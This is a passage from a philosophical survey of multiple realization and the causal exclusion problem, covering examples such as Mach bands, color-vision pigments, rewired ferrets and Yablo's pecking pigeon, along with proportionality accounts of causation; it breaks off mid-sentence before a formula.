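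Shapiro sometimes put the second half more strongly, saying that if the realizers are different kinds then they are not the same kind. That doesn't follow, because teeth and fillings are different kinds of material but can both belong to the class of things with a certain hardness. The weaker version, about laws, is harder to answer because a reply has to identify an actual law.

Weiskopf offers one about eyes. People looking at a surface that changes gradually from dark to light see a thin, extra-dark stripe where the change begins and an extra-bright one where it ends. The stripes, known as Mach bands, are not in the light itself. Horseshoe crabs, which have compound eyes, also show the effect, as do cats. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which each light receptor dampens the signals of its neighbors. Suppose, to simplify, that receptor $i$ receives an amount of light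 $e_i$ and that each neighbor subtracts a tenth of its own light from the output:

$$r_i = e_i - 0.1\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}) .$$

If the light across a row of receptors is 10, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16, 16, and stays level beyond both ends, the outputs are 8, 8, 7.8, 9.6, 11.2, 13, 12.8, 12.8. The output dips just before the slope and peaks just after it, which gives the dark and bright stripes.

The crab and the mammal carry out this subtraction through different mechanisms. In the crab's eye, branches from the main nerve cells form a nearly random tangle and inhibit neighboring units by releasing histamine. In mammals, a separate layer of cells with very specific connections seems to do it first, and the transmitter is GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that do it without transmitters. All of these systems sharpen edges, and anything that sharpens edges in this way should produce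 Mach bands.

Weiskopf admits that some researchers doubt that lateral inhibition in the retina explains Mach bands. If they are right, the example no longer supports a law about perception, but it still shows different mechanisms performing the same function. Shapiro took lateral inhibition as a sign that there are very few ways to build a working eye. Weiskopf can agree, because a constraint like "neighboring receptors must inhibit one another" is about what the parts do, so different kinds of parts could satisfy it.

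### Properties of wholes and properties of parts

Gillett replied to Shapiro in 2003 by questioning what Gillett calls the flat view of realization. On this view, a property and its realizer belong to the same object, and the realizer has all the powers of the property it realizes. Gillett prefers the dimensioned view, which allows the realizers to be properties of the object's parts and to have quite different powers from the property they realize.

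Aizawa and Gillett's *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences* illustrates this with the channels that let potassium into and out of nerve cells. A channel consists of several protein molecules. When the nearby electric charge changes, the proteins shift position and together form a gate that potassium ions pass through quickly and other ions don't. Only the whole channel has the property of being such a gate. On the flat view, the proteins' properties could not realize the channel's property, which is a good reason to doubt that the flat view describes what biologists are doing.

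The dimensioned view avoids Shapiro's dilemma. The atoms in steel and aluminum corkscrews have different properties and bonds, but both sets of atoms enable their corkscrews to remove corks. So the realizers differ in ways that matter to removing corks, while the corkscrews share the power to do it. Aizawa and Gillett raise the same objection to Kim, who inferred that a kind with varied realizers must have varied powers. That inference depends on the flat view, which Kim's opponents do not hold.

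This reply makes multiple realization too easy to find. Thomas Polger and Shapiro object that Aizawa and Gillett would count a difference of one molecule as multiple realization. Aizawa denies this in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022), arguing that only differences in properties that contribute to the realized property count. For example, two pigments in the eye may differ both in the light they absorb and in their polarity, but only the first difference is relevant to seeing color. This rule excludes a lot, but corkscrews made of two different metals still count as two realizations. In Endicott's terms, the variation is shallow, because both metals are rigid and an identity theorist could point to their shared rigidity.

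Aizawa's other reply, from 2013, concerns what he calls compensatory differences. A change in one realizing property can make up for a change in another, so that the result is exactly the same. The electrical resistance of a wire is a convenient example:

$$R = \rho\,\frac{L}{A} .$$

Here $L$ is the wire's length, $A$ is the area of its cross-section, and $\rho$ depends on the material. Doubling both the length and the area gives a second wire with the same resistance. Length and area are both causally relevant, and the wires differ in both, but no finer measurement of resistance will tell them apart. Different realizers therefore don't always produce slightly different results. They can also share a law that isn't dull, since Ohm's law applies to both wires.

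This kind of variation does less damage to the identity theory. The two wires share a physical property, which the formula specifies, just as two samples of gas at the same temperature share a mean energy. Polger and Shapiro made roughly this response in an exchange with Aizawa under their post *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*. They said nobody had thought this kind of variation could block a reduction, which is what multiple realization is supposed to do. They conceded that the disagreement might be partly about the word. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they say the "job description" of multiple realization requires it to be incompatible with theories that identify the mind with the brain. Aizawa and Gillett want to describe a relation that scientists keep finding, whatever it implies about identity, so they naturally find far more cases of it.

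### The recipe

Polger and Shapiro developed their own account in a 2012 paper and then in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), the first book on the subject. They call it the official recipe. In the version given in *On Multiple Realization*, on the Blog of the APA, things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions, which amount to the following:

1. One science or model, S1, puts As and Bs in the same kind.
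2. Another, S2, puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead S2 to separate them are among the features that lead S1 to group them together.
4. The difference that S2 finds between As and Bs is distinct from the ordinary variation that S1 finds within the kind.

The third condition is that the things must be, in Polger and Shapiro's phrase, "differently the same". A difference between two realizers must help explain how each performs the shared function. If it only explains why one performs the function better than the other, or is irrelevant to the function, the two are different but do not meet this condition.

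Watches show how this works. A digital watch and an analogue one both keep time, and a jeweler would repair them in different ways. What the jeweler notices, a circuit in one and a set of gears in the other, is also what makes each of them keep time, so they pass. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths fail, because that is the sort of variation we expect among analogue watches. An hourglass and a watch fail at the first condition, since Polger and Shapiro think an hourglass isn't enough like a watch. (Someone who was interested in timekeepers generally would presumably disagree.)

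In another of Shapiro's examples, two mechanical watches have springs of slightly different lengths, so one runs fast and the other slow. The springs contribute to keeping time, but the difference between them shows up only as a difference in how the watches keep time, so the fourth condition excludes it. Earlier versions of that condition required the difference between the realizers to be *greater* than the difference in function. The later wording, "distinct from", seems better because there is no obvious scale for comparing a spring's length with minutes lost per day.

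### Eyes, pigments and ferrets

Polger and Shapiro seem to have changed their minds about whether camera eyes and compound eyes are a case of multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they rejected the case in 2012 and accepted it in 2016. The 2012 argument it reports is about the light-sensitive chemicals in the eyes. Both chemicals do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but a finer description shows that they are sensitive to different ranges of light, so the eyes do different things. Neither description gives us eyes that do the same thing in different ways.

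That argument leaves out the optics. A camera eye focuses light through a single lens, while a compound eye gathers it with many small units, and these arrangements help explain how each eye lets its owner see. The eyes pass the recipe's test when we apply it to their optics but fail when we apply it to their pigments alone. These verdicts are compatible if the recipe tests particular differences rather than whole organs, so whether an eye is a good example depends on which difference someone picks.

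The pigments in human eyes have caused a longer dispute. In men with normal color vision, the pigment that absorbs red light comes in at least two forms. One has the amino acid serine at position 180 of the protein and the other has alanine, and the two absorb light most strongly at slightly different wavelengths. Men with either form can pass the Ishihara test, in which people pick out numerals on colored plates. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that normal color vision has two realizations.

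Polger and Shapiro reply that the pigments fail the fourth condition. People with normal color vision differ slightly in which colors they can tell apart, and the difference in pigments is just the source of that variation, like the difference between the two springs. Aizawa responds by looking further along the chain of reactions. After a pigment molecule absorbs light, it activates a protein called transducin, which passes the signal on. Transducin also has known mutations, and since it acts after the pigment has absorbed the light, variation in it should not affect which colors a person can distinguish. In principle, this avoids the objection. But Aizawa argues only that the mutations are likely to change relevant properties of the protein, and a skeptic could reasonably ask for an example of two people in whom they do.

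In an experiment published in 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur redirected nerve fibers from ferrets' eyes to a relay station in the brain that normally handles sound. They did this early in the animals' development, so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed "visual orientation modules", groups of cells that respond to lines at particular angles. The rewired ferrets could see, but they did significantly worse than normal ferrets on tests of visual discrimination.

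Shapiro argued in 2008 that the ferrets are not the ideal case of multiple realization they appear to be, although philosophers had cited this sort of flexibility in its favor for decades. If multiple realization requires exactly the same visual function, the two groups don't qualify, because one sees worse. If similar functions are enough, the ferrets resemble the fast and slow watches, since the differences between their brains explain only the differences in their vision. Polger adds that the rewired cortex works much as normal visual cortex does. On that reading, the experiment shows auditory cortex turning into something like visual cortex rather than providing a second way of seeing.

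Polger and Shapiro dismiss milder cases of rewiring because the rewired area changes its function rather than performing the same function in a different way. After nerve damage, for example, an area of a monkey's brain that used to respond to one part of the hand may start to respond to another part.

Aizawa objects that the ferrets were not a fair test. Their ancestors never faced this kind of surgery, so we shouldn't expect natural selection to have equipped them to recover fully from it. A better example would be something we would expect natural selection to keep constant, such as the reflex that moves our eyes to steady our vision when we turn our heads. Our heads grow between infancy and adulthood, and the reflex has to adjust to keep working. Polger and Shapiro answered that evolution produces all sorts of outcomes, so they would not generally expect it to satisfy their conditions,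 although it sometimes does. That reply seems a little hasty, since Aizawa had given a specific reason to expect constancy in this case.

### Objections to relying on the sciences

The first two conditions leave it to the sciences to say which things are the same and which are different. Danny Booth (2018) worried that scientists may not be able to. Many of them regard the question of when two mental states are the same as philosophical, and hand it back. Others define a capacity by the experiment they use to study it, so laboratories with different protocols may not be studying the same thing. Still others define it by behavior alone, which Polger and Shapiro reject because the same behavior can come from different psychological functions. (The machine that looks up sums in a table is a case of this.)

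Mark Couch agreed that scientists often differ over how to classify things, and found two accounts in the book of what makes a difference relevant. In one place, a difference matters if the scientists who study the realizers say it does. In another, it matters if it helps to explain the function. These accounts could give different answers, because whether a difference helps to explain a function is a fact about the world, and scientists might be wrong about it.

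Polger and Shapiro replied to both in 2018 that they had never meant to tie multiple realization to the whims of scientists. They take a science's classifications to be our best evidence about which distinctions are real, and they accept that this evidence can mislead. The reply is sensible, but if classifications are only evidence, then some further fact makes two functions the same, and the recipe doesn't specify that fact.

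Mazviita Chirimuuta made nearly the opposite complaint, that the book paid too little attention to science. It uses corkscrews to develop its conditions and brings in biology mainly to show that supposed examples fail them. Chirimuuta would have started from research in which biologists already think in terms of functions, such as work on robustness, the ability of living systems to keep a function going while their parts change. The fourth condition would probably exclude many of these cases, as it excluded the ferrets, and Chirimuuta suspects that it therefore misses something important about living things. Polger and Shapiro replied that functional thinking is acceptable as a method, but that being able to usefully describe a system by its function doesn't show that the system is multiply realizable.

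Umut Baysan objected instead that a book about what actually occurs doesn't seem to address what *could* occur, which was the main question for many philosophers. Polger and Shapiro answered that claims about possibility need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases of multiple realization. They think such cases are uncommon but don't claim there are none. They think some psychological kinds are probably identical to neural kinds, and others may well have several realizers.

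### Degeneracy in brain scans

In *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (2010), Carrie Figdor had already done something close to what Chirimuuta asked for. She noticed that neuroscientists have their own concept of multiple realization, which they borrowed from biology and call degeneracy. It means that structurally different elements can perform the same function or yield the same output. In the brain, more than one structure can support a given cognitive function in different people, in one person at different times, or in one person at the same time.

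Researchers adopted the concept of degeneracy partly because brain scans repeatedly conflicted with the expectation that each function has one location. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which indicate how active millions of neurons are within a few cubic millimeters. Different areas sometimes show activity when several people perform the same task, or even when one person repeats it. Researchers who accept degeneracy don't have to treat these results as anomalies.

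As Figdor recognizes, the scans alone do not settle whether a function is multiply realized. Some degenerate systems are cases of multiple realization and others are not, and much depends on what counts as a structure. Suppose two people recognize an object using the same three brain areas, but the areas influence one another differently. Figdor distinguishes a weak sense of "network", in which these are the same network because they have the same members, from a strong sense, in which they are different networks because the interactions differ. The problem of grain therefore reappears within neuroscience, and it affects functions as well as structures. Scientists once assigned speech production to Broca's area, and they now think the area also helps to process grammar and musical structure, among other things.

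Figdor's evidence weakens Bechtel and Mundale's argument from averaging. Aizawa and Gillett point out that researchers routinely use mathematical techniques to remove individual variation from their scans. The results show that brains have something in common, but they can't show how much brains differ. On the other hand, if two people do equally well on a task in a scanner, that shows only that they produced the same output. They may have used different strategies, in which case Polger and Shapiro would say that they performed different functions. Figdor concludes only that multiple realization in the brain is a viable hypothesis.

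The numbers are clearer for a simpler system, the three-neuron circuit that produces a digestive rhythm in lobsters. Weiskopf describes simulations by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder that varied the number, types and strengths of the circuit's connections. Of the resulting networks, 452,516 produced the right pattern of bursts by fairly strict criteria. In a separate experiment, researchers replaced one neuron in a real circuit with an electronic one and could still get the normal rhythm. We can record and compare rhythms, so there is little room to argue that the function has changed. It is harder to make such a comparison for recognizing an object or feeling hungry.

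### Who decides that the function is the same

The recipe is useful once we have agreed on a function, but many of the disputes about it are about which function to use. Aizawa takes the function of the pigments to be normal color vision, which everyone who passes the Ishihara test has. Polger and Shapiro pay attention to the small differences among those people. Both descriptions come from vision science, so we can't choose between them by deferring to vision science. Bechtel and Mundale thought that the answer depends on why we are making the comparison. That seems right, although it means that two researchers with different purposes could disagree about whether the same pair of men is a case of multiple realization without either being mistaken.

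Whether two systems perform the same function also depends on what we mean by "function". Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, compare two ways of describing pain. A computational description pairs inputs with outputs and includes as little as possible about the body. A complete description of what pain evolved to do would include the history of a particular lineage and facts about how its members are built. A person and an octopus could easily share a state under the computational description but probably not under the evolutionary one, even if we had the same information about their brains in both cases. Polger and Shapiro suspect that multiple realization seems obvious to so many philosophers because they have computational descriptions in mind.

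## Whether the kind or its realizer is the cause

Whether two creatures share a mental state would matter less if mental states had no effects. Jaegwon Kim argued that they have none if they are distinct from their realizers. Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. Her arm moves because motor neurons release a chemical onto her muscles, and those neurons fire because of earlier brain activity, including the neural state that realizes her desire. If that neural state is enough to make her eat, a desire distinct from it seems to contribute nothing.

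The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as a clash between four principles that are each plausible alone. We can arrange them as an argument:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So Jennie's eating has one, presumably the neural state that realizes her desire.
2. Her desire is not identical to that neural state.
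3. If an event has a sufficient cause, it has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination.
4. Her eating is not a case of overdetermination.
5. So her desire did not cause her to eat.

Overdetermination occurs when two independent processes lead to the same effect, as when lightning strikes a house just as a lit match falls into the garbage. Jennie's desire depends on her neural state, so the two aren't independent. The words "at the same time" in premise 3 allow for chains, in which one sufficient cause produces the next.

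Philosophers usually support premise 1 with conservation laws and with neuroscience's success in tracing behavior to the brain. Multiple realizability supports premise 2, so Putnam's argument that mental states are not neural states becomes part of an argument that mental states have no effects. Kim avoids this conclusion by using local reductions to deny premise 2. If human pain is a certain neural state, it causes whatever that state causes.

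Anyone who accepts the other two premises has to reject premise 3 or accept the conclusion, which Jerry Fodor said would be "the end of the world". The conclusion may also apply beyond psychology, since economic and biological states have physical realizers too.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo responded in 1992 with the example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a crimson target, and she pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for this. By premise 3, its being red, a different and more general property, could not also have been a cause. But its being red seems to be the better candidate for the cause, because saying that she pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a scarlet one.

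Yablo concluded that causes must be proportional to their effects, containing enough detail to account for the effect and no more. His test uses the idea of screening off. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* defines one event as screening off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off crimson, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that was not crimson. Colored does not screen off red, because she would have ignored a target of another color. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any more general one.

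Yablo thought that a desire is related to its neural realizer as red is to crimson. If so, the desire can be the proportional cause, and the neural state is too specific. But a crimson thing has to be red as a matter of logic, whereas many physicalists think that brain states determine mental states only in worlds that resemble ours in the right respects. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies therefore looked for a version of proportionality that did not depend on the comparison with colors.

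### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. In their account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditionals are true:

$$F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G .$$

The arrow with a box means "if this were so, that would be so", and ¬ means "not". The left-hand conditional, which we can call the presence condition, requires G to be present in every relevantly similar situation where F is present. The right-hand one, the absence condition, requires G to be absent in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent.

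Their drug example shows what each condition does. A patient can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg of a drug, and any dose of 150 mg or more cures the illness. One patient takes 150 mg and recovers. There are several ways to describe what made the difference:

| Proposed cause | Presence condition | Absence condition |
|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | Fails, since 100 mg does not cure | Holds |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | Holds | Fails, since 200 mg also cures |
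| A dose of at least 150 mg | Holds | Holds |

The presence condition removes causes that are too vague, and the absence condition removes causes that are too specific.

To explain "relevantly similar", List and Menzies adapt David Lewis's theory, which places possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar ones closest in. "If F, then G" is true if G holds in every F-world in the smallest sphere that contains one. Lewis assumed that the innermost sphere contains only the actual world, since no other world resembles ours as closely as ours resembles itself. This assumption, called strong centering, would make the presence condition useless. "A dose above 50 mg" would pass just because our patient took more than 50 mg and recovered, since the actual world would be the only one to check.

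List and Menzies therefore assume only weak centering, which lets the innermost sphere contain worlds besides the actual one. If the patient took 100 mg and stayed ill in one of those worlds, "a dose above 50 mg" fails, as it should.

### What made the monkey reach

Their main case, which they take from the philosopher James Woodward, is a real experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from single neurons in the parietal reach region, a brain area that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. They hoped to build devices that would let paralyzed people control a prosthesis by intending to move. Their program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

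The program used each neuron's average firing rate. Many firing patterns share an average, since a neuron that fires twenty times in a second can do so evenly or in bursts. Each intention therefore has many realizers at the level of individual neurons. Suppose on one occasion a monkey has intention M, firing pattern N realizes it, and the monkey performs reach B. By premise 3, N, not M, caused B.

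List and Menzies draw the opposite conclusion. The intention meets both conditions, because the monkey would reach if it had the intention and would not reach otherwise. The firing pattern meets the presence condition but not the absence condition. If the monkey had not had exactly that pattern, it would have had a slightly different one that realized the same intention, and it would still have reached.

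The recordings support only part of this. They show that average rates carry information about the target, which makes it plausible that the exact timing doesn't matter. But Andersen's program found correlations. To show that the timing makes no difference, someone would have to change it while keeping the averages fixed and see whether the monkey still reached for the same target, as List and Menzies assume it would.

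### When the realizer is a cause as well

List and Menzies also prove exactly when an intention and its realizer are both causes. Suppose the intention M makes a difference to the monkey's reaching, B. Then the realizer N meets the presence condition. M occurs whenever N does, and both occur in the actual world, so the closest N-worlds are among the closest M-worlds. Since the monkey reaches in all the closest M-worlds, it reaches in all the closest N-worlds.

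That leaves the absence condition. The closest worlds without N can be of two sorts. In some, the monkey lacks the intention, and we already know that it doesn't reach. In others, it has the same intention with a different firing pattern, and whether the condition holds depends on whether the monkey reaches in these worlds.

If the monkey still reaches in at least one of them, N fails the absence condition. The intention is then a cause of the reach, and the firing pattern is not. List and Menzies call the causal relation between M and B realization-insensitive in this case. They call the result downwards exclusion because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. If the monkey reaches in none of them, the relation is realization-sensitive, and both M and N are causes.

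The realizer can also be the only cause. Suppose a different pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson things. Crimson meets both conditions, but red fails the presence condition because the pigeon ignores scarlet. This is upwards exclusion, which Kim expected to be the general outcome.

In this last case and in the case where both are causes, the effect depends on the particular realizer. The two cases differ in how remote the worlds are that have the same intention but a different firing pattern and no reach. If the innermost sphere contains such a world, the intention fails the presence condition and only the firing pattern is a cause. If all such worlds are farther out, the intention meets the condition and both are causes.

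Restated in terms of difference-makers, premise 3 therefore holds in some systems and fails in others. It also no longer favors physical causes, because a mental cause can exclude a neural one. The variety of realizers that supported premise 2 can now support the claim that the mental state is the cause, but only if the other realizers would have had the same effect. A state with a hundred realizers could still fail to be a cause of a particular act if only one of them leads to it.

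List and Menzies expect most higher-level causal relations to be realization-insensitive. They rely on Lewis's observation, which Woodward developed, that people hesitate to call something a cause if its connection to the effect is too delicate. Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have been hired moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who die. Without the letter those descendants would never have existed, so they would never have died, but nobody would say the letter killed them. Almost any change along the way would have broken the connection. Firing a large bullet at someone from point-blank range, by contrast, would kill them under nearly any circumstances.

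This explains why we assume that a mental cause would work with a different realizer, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true of any particular brain. List and Menzies accept that the question is empirical and allow that some mental properties may turn out to be identical to neural ones.

### Other ideas of causation

Kim would not have accepted the pigeon as a counterexample, because he thought of causation as production, a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it means that the effect reliably follows, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to become pregnant, even though the pills make no difference to it.

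That challenge is fair but doesn't remove the worry completely. As *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out, some versions of the exclusion argument require only that the neural state be sufficient for the act, not that it be a difference-maker. Anyone who replies that the mental state is still relevant must also explain why it's unproblematic for the act to have both causes. List and Menzies point to a difference from ordinary overdetermination. If lightning and a match both start a fire, we can ask what would have happened with the lightning alone, but we can't ask what would have happened if the monkey had had the firing pattern without the intention it realizes.

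A different objection is that List and Menzies demand too much of a cause. In *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri respond to a companion chapter by List and Menzies and prefer Woodward's theory, in which X causes Y if *some* intervention on X would change Y. If we repainted the crimson target blue, Sophie would stop pecking, so its being crimson was a cause of her pecking, and so was its being red. By the same reasoning, the intention and the firing pattern both cause the reach, and premise 3 is false.

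Marras and Yli-Vakkuri would keep the two conditions as requirements on a good explanation. They think this fits Fodor's view better, since Fodor believed that mental causes work through physical mechanisms. He wanted psychology to have its own explanations, not causal powers independent of the brain's. Their proposal gives a simple answer to Kim, but leaves open why "red" is the better explanation.

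### A crimson disk and a blue one

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, shows that the absence condition can give the wrong result even in the pigeon's case. Scientists draw a disk at random from a box containing one crimson disk and one blue one. They draw the crimson disk, and Sophie pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked, so crimson passes the absence condition. It also passes the presence condition, and therefore counts as a cause alongside red.

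The pigeon has not changed, and she would still peck at any shade of red. But List and Menzies define realization-insensitivity by what happens in the closest worlds where the disk is red without being crimson, and in this case the disk is not red in any of the closest worlds where it isn't crimson. Their definition therefore depends on which alternatives are closest as well as on how the pigeon works. Yablo had noticed the same problem. In his example, Socrates is such a sloppy drinker that he could not have drunk the hemlock without guzzling it. His death then depends on the guzzling, although drinking the hemlock in any way would have killed him.

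Jäger repairs the account with a condition adapted from Yablo. An event $x$ is *required* for $y$ if, for every more general event $z$ that $x$ guarantees,

$$(\neg x \wedge z) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg y .$$

An event $x$ is required for an effect only if the effect would not have occurred had the more general event $z$ occurred without $x$. To test whether the disk's being crimson is required, let $z$ be its being red. If the disk had been red but not crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so its being crimson is not required. It no longer matters that the box contained no red disk of another shade.

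But this condition also rules out red. Suppose Sophie also pecks at worms, and let $z$ be the disk's being red *or* having a worm on it, which follows from its being red. If $z$ had held without the disk's being red, there would have been a worm on it, and Sophie would still have pecked. So red is not required either. We can rule out almost any cause this way, by adding an alternative that would have produced the same effect.

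Jäger answers by ignoring "badly disjunctive" events. On one definition, which uses Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others, an event is badly disjunctive if we can divide it into alternatives that are each much more natural than the whole. "Red or has a worm on it" is an example. Being in pain may also be a disjunction, of an enormous number of detailed neural states, but Jäger thinks it is no less natural than those states, and perhaps more natural.

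Kim would have disputed this, since he compared pain to jade. Jäger's repair works for mental causes only if that comparison is wrong, so it can't be used to show that pain is a genuine kind.

Jäger also objects to weak centering. Whether the higher-level event passes the presence condition depends on how large the innermost sphere is, and List and Menzies don't say what determines its size. Ordinary speech does not seem to help their case. Suppose Anna bets Beth that the light would come on if she flicked the switch. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth has to pay, even if the wiring is bad and the light could easily have stayed off.

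To avoid weak centering, Jäger replaces the presence condition with a requirement that the cause be *enough*, meaning that the effect requires no more specific version of it. The target's being colored is not enough for Sophie to peck, because it must be red. Strictly, its being red is not enough either, since Sophie must also be able to move and the target must be within reach. Jäger accepts that the full cause is a long conjunction of such facts.

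The new account restores the exclusion principle for difference-makers. Suppose an intention and its realizer both caused the same reach. Since the intention is enough, no more specific version of it is required, so the realizer is not required and therefore isn't a cause. This contradicts the supposition, so at most one of them is a cause, and it can be the intention. Jäger gives up premise 1, read as a claim about difference-makers. On this account, some physical effects have a higher-level cause and no microphysical one.

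### Too many ways to describe a cause

Jäger's problem with worms is one form of a general difficulty. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that proportionality doesn't select the explanations that scientists give. Her target is Woodward's 2010 version, which treats causes as variables and requires a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect.

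A variable could have just two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks when the target is scarlet and doesn't when it is cyan, so the two values match pecking and not pecking one-to-one, just as red and not red do. The requirement therefore gives us no reason to prefer the more general description. We can construct such a variable for any event by taking the precise state that preceded it as one value and some precise state that would have prevented it as the other.

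A natural response is that the scarlet-cyan variable leaves out too many possibilities. If we also require the values to cover every way in which the effect might or might not have come about, red explains the pecking better than scarlet. But a real pigeon might also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so the best explanation of the pecking would be that the pigeon saw a red target or that one of these other things happened. Likewise, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes, but would have to cite foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or an earthquake.

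Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could help. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red makes Sophie peck only in adequate light, for example, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. The long disjunction depends on all these conditions together, so it's less stable than red alone. But we can write each condition into the variable ("red and well lit, or food and moving air, or…"). No scientist would use the resulting variable, even though it is one-to-one, covers every possibility and depends on no background conditions.

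She concludes that the theory needs a limit on which variables may compete. The limit could be metaphysical, such as Lewis's natural properties, or practical, such as a preference for things people can manipulate. Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, proposes that causes must be cohesive, which would exclude the disjunction of red, food and tickling.

List and Menzies avoid the scarlet-cyan variable because they always compare the presence of a property with its absence. But their account still allows the disjunctions, since "red or has a worm on it" meets both of their conditions, as Jäger notes. Proportionality can help us choose between red and crimson only if we already have another reason to leave out the gerrymandered options. Kim raised much the same problem about jade. We can't use an account of causation to work out which groupings are kinds if the account has to assume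 an answer.

In *Against proportionality* (2012), Shapiro and Sober argue against the requirement itself, which they state as the rule that a causal claim should include no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. They start from the idea that causal claims are contrastive, with an explicit or implicit "rather than", and use it to answer both the defense that claims with extra detail are false and the defense that they are true but misleading. For example, it seems true that Sophie pecked because the target was crimson rather than blue, and false that she pecked because it was crimson rather than scarlet. If so, whether the claim is true depends on the contrast, and the detail in "crimson" is not a fault in itself.

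List and Menzies agree that causal claims are contrastive, but they take the standard contrast to be the absence of the cause, so "crimson" means crimson rather than not crimson. On that reading, the claim that crimson is the cause is false when other shades of red are among the closest alternatives. But someone holding a crimson disk and a blue one might reasonably mean crimson rather than blue.

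### Woodward's weaker requirement

Woodward later gave up the idea that proportionality always favors the coarser description. In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), he drops the rule against irrelevant detail, makes proportionality a matter of degree, and says that a causal claim can be true without being proportional. A choice of variable is more proportional the more fully the resulting claims about what depends on what avoid falsehood and omission.

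Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, illustrates the change with a picture hook that can hold 20 pounds. A 32-pound picture falls off the wall. On Yablo's view, the cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. But we can also explain the fall by giving the exact weight and the rule that the hook fails at any weight above 20 pounds. This explanation is accurate and omits nothing, so it fully satisfies Woodward's new requirement.

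Hitchcock even prefers the exact weight, because it also helps determine what the picture costs to ship and whether one person can lift it. The variable "more than 20 pounds or not" is useful only for this hook. Woodward agrees that explaining several effects may call for a finer description than explaining one. But he points out that the pressure of a thin gas depends almost entirely on its temperature and volume. An explanation that gave the position of every molecule would be correct but contain more than anyone needs.

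This version is easier to defend but does less to answer Kim. It lets psychologists ignore firing patterns that add nothing, but it leaves open that those patterns are causes.

### Measuring proportionality

Most of these examples are deterministic, and *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's book, complains that Woodward has far less to say about causes that only change the probability of an effect. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, use a measure that covers both. For a cause $C$ and an effect $E$, it is

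$$\text{NVI} = \frac{H(E\mid C) + H(C\mid E)}{H(C,E)} .$$

$H$ stands for uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. $H(E\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about the effect once we know the cause, and it is high if the cause is too vague. $H(C\mid E)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about the cause once we know the effect, and it is high if the cause contains irrelevant detail. Dividing by the uncertainty about both together puts the result between 0 and 1, and 0 means perfect proportionality. (Strictly, the measure uses probabilities under interventions on the cause. In the model that Gebharter and Eronen use, these are the same as the ordinary ones.)

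Their numbers are easier to follow with an imaginary monkey that has four equally common firing patterns. Patterns 1 and 2 realize an intention to reach left, patterns 3 and 4 realize an intention to reach right, and the monkey always does what it intends. The intention and the reach determine each other, so the intention scores 0. The firing pattern also determines the reach, but the reach leaves two patterns equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Dividing that by the two bits of uncertainty in the pattern and reach together gives the pattern a score of 0.5, so it is less proportional than the intention.

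Now suppose that pattern 3 realizes the intention to reach left, although the monkey still reaches right when it has that pattern. Knowing the intention leaves 0.689 bits of uncertainty about the reach, and knowing the reach leaves 0.5 bits about the intention. Dividing the sum of these by the 1.5 bits of joint uncertainty gives the intention a score of 0.793. The firing pattern still scores 0.5, and its lower score means it is now more proportional. Gebharter and Eronen therefore agree with List and Menzies that only evidence about the particular system can settle which level is more proportional.

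They are more doubtful that the higher-level state, rather than its realizer, will usually be the cause. In their version, realization-insensitivity requires all the realizers of a state to have the same probabilistic effect. If an intention leads to an act with probability 0.7 when one pattern realizes it and 0.69 when another does, the condition is not met. Brains are complicated enough that small differences like this are probably common.

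This seems to be a problem mostly for the strict definition. A difference of 0.01 would hardly change the scores, and Gebharter and Eronen give an example in which realization-insensitivity fails but the higher-level cause is still slightly more proportional, at 0.977 against 0.983. However, that example strengthens their other complaint. If proportionality comes in degrees, it seems arbitrary to call one variable the cause and not another that scores almost as well.

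They also think that proportionality measures the wrong thing. If we want to know how much power a cause has, we should ask how much control over the effect we would gain by controlling the cause. They measure this as the share of our uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes:

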